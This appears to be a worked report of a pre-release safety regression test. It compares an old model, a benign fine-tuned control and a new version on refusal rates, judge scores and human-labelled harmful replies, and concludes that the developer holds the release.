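The developer names the metric in advance, in this case the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests. If the rate falls and the 95% interval for the change excludes zero, the developer holds the release and investigates.

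All versions ran on one server with the same prompts, system prompt and settings. The same judge scored every version. The model has no reasoning phase.

The first three columns of figures show changes or distances from the old version. For the first two metrics, the resolution is the minimum detectable drift. For the other two, it is the share of answers that would have to be completely reversed to take the metric above its range for an unchanged version.

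| Metric | Old version tested again | Benign control | New version | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | −1 point | −8 points | −10 points (−15.9 to −4.1) | 8.4 points |
| Judge's rating on 40 advice questions, out of 7 | +0.03 | +0.15 | +0.20 (−0.09 to +0.49) | 0.42 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence on 300 value questions | 0.008 to 0.013 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.09 bits | About 1 answer in 300 |
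| Embedding distance on the same questions | 0.047 to 0.053 | 0.06 | 0.06 | About 6% of answers |

Refusals fell, but the judge's rating rose. The rise is within noise, and the judge rated replies to different prompts, so it doesn't cast doubt on the fall in refusals. The divergence shows a large change and the embedding distance shows a small one. The benign control's values were almost the same as the update's on both metrics, so ordinary fine-tuning probably explains most of the change on the value questions. None of these results shows whether the new answers to harmful requests are themselves harmful.

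In a follow-up test, the developer gave 400 new harmful requests to all three versions. People labeled each reply without knowing which version had written it. Redirections to a safer topic counted as refusals.

| Replies to 400 new requests | Old version | Benign control | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 364 (91%) | 332 (83%) | 328 (82%) |
| Harmful replies | 28 (7%) | 48 (12%) | 52 (13%) |

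Between the old and new versions, 36 replies went from harmless to harmful and 12 went the other way. The harm rate rose by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 9.3. Between the control and the new version, 20 replies became harmful and 16 became harmless. The harm rate rose by 1 point, with an interval from −1.9 to +3.9 and an equivalence bound of 3.5 points.

The new version gives harmful help more often than the old one on requests it should decline. A harmless update of the same size had nearly the same effect, so there is no evidence that the customer-service examples taught the model harmful behaviour, although they may have added up to 3.5 points to the harm rate. The test didn't establish a change in the quality of the model's advice, but a change of up to 0.45 points in the judge's rating remains possible. The developer will hold the release, add examples of appropriate refusals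 to the training data and repeat the test on new requests.
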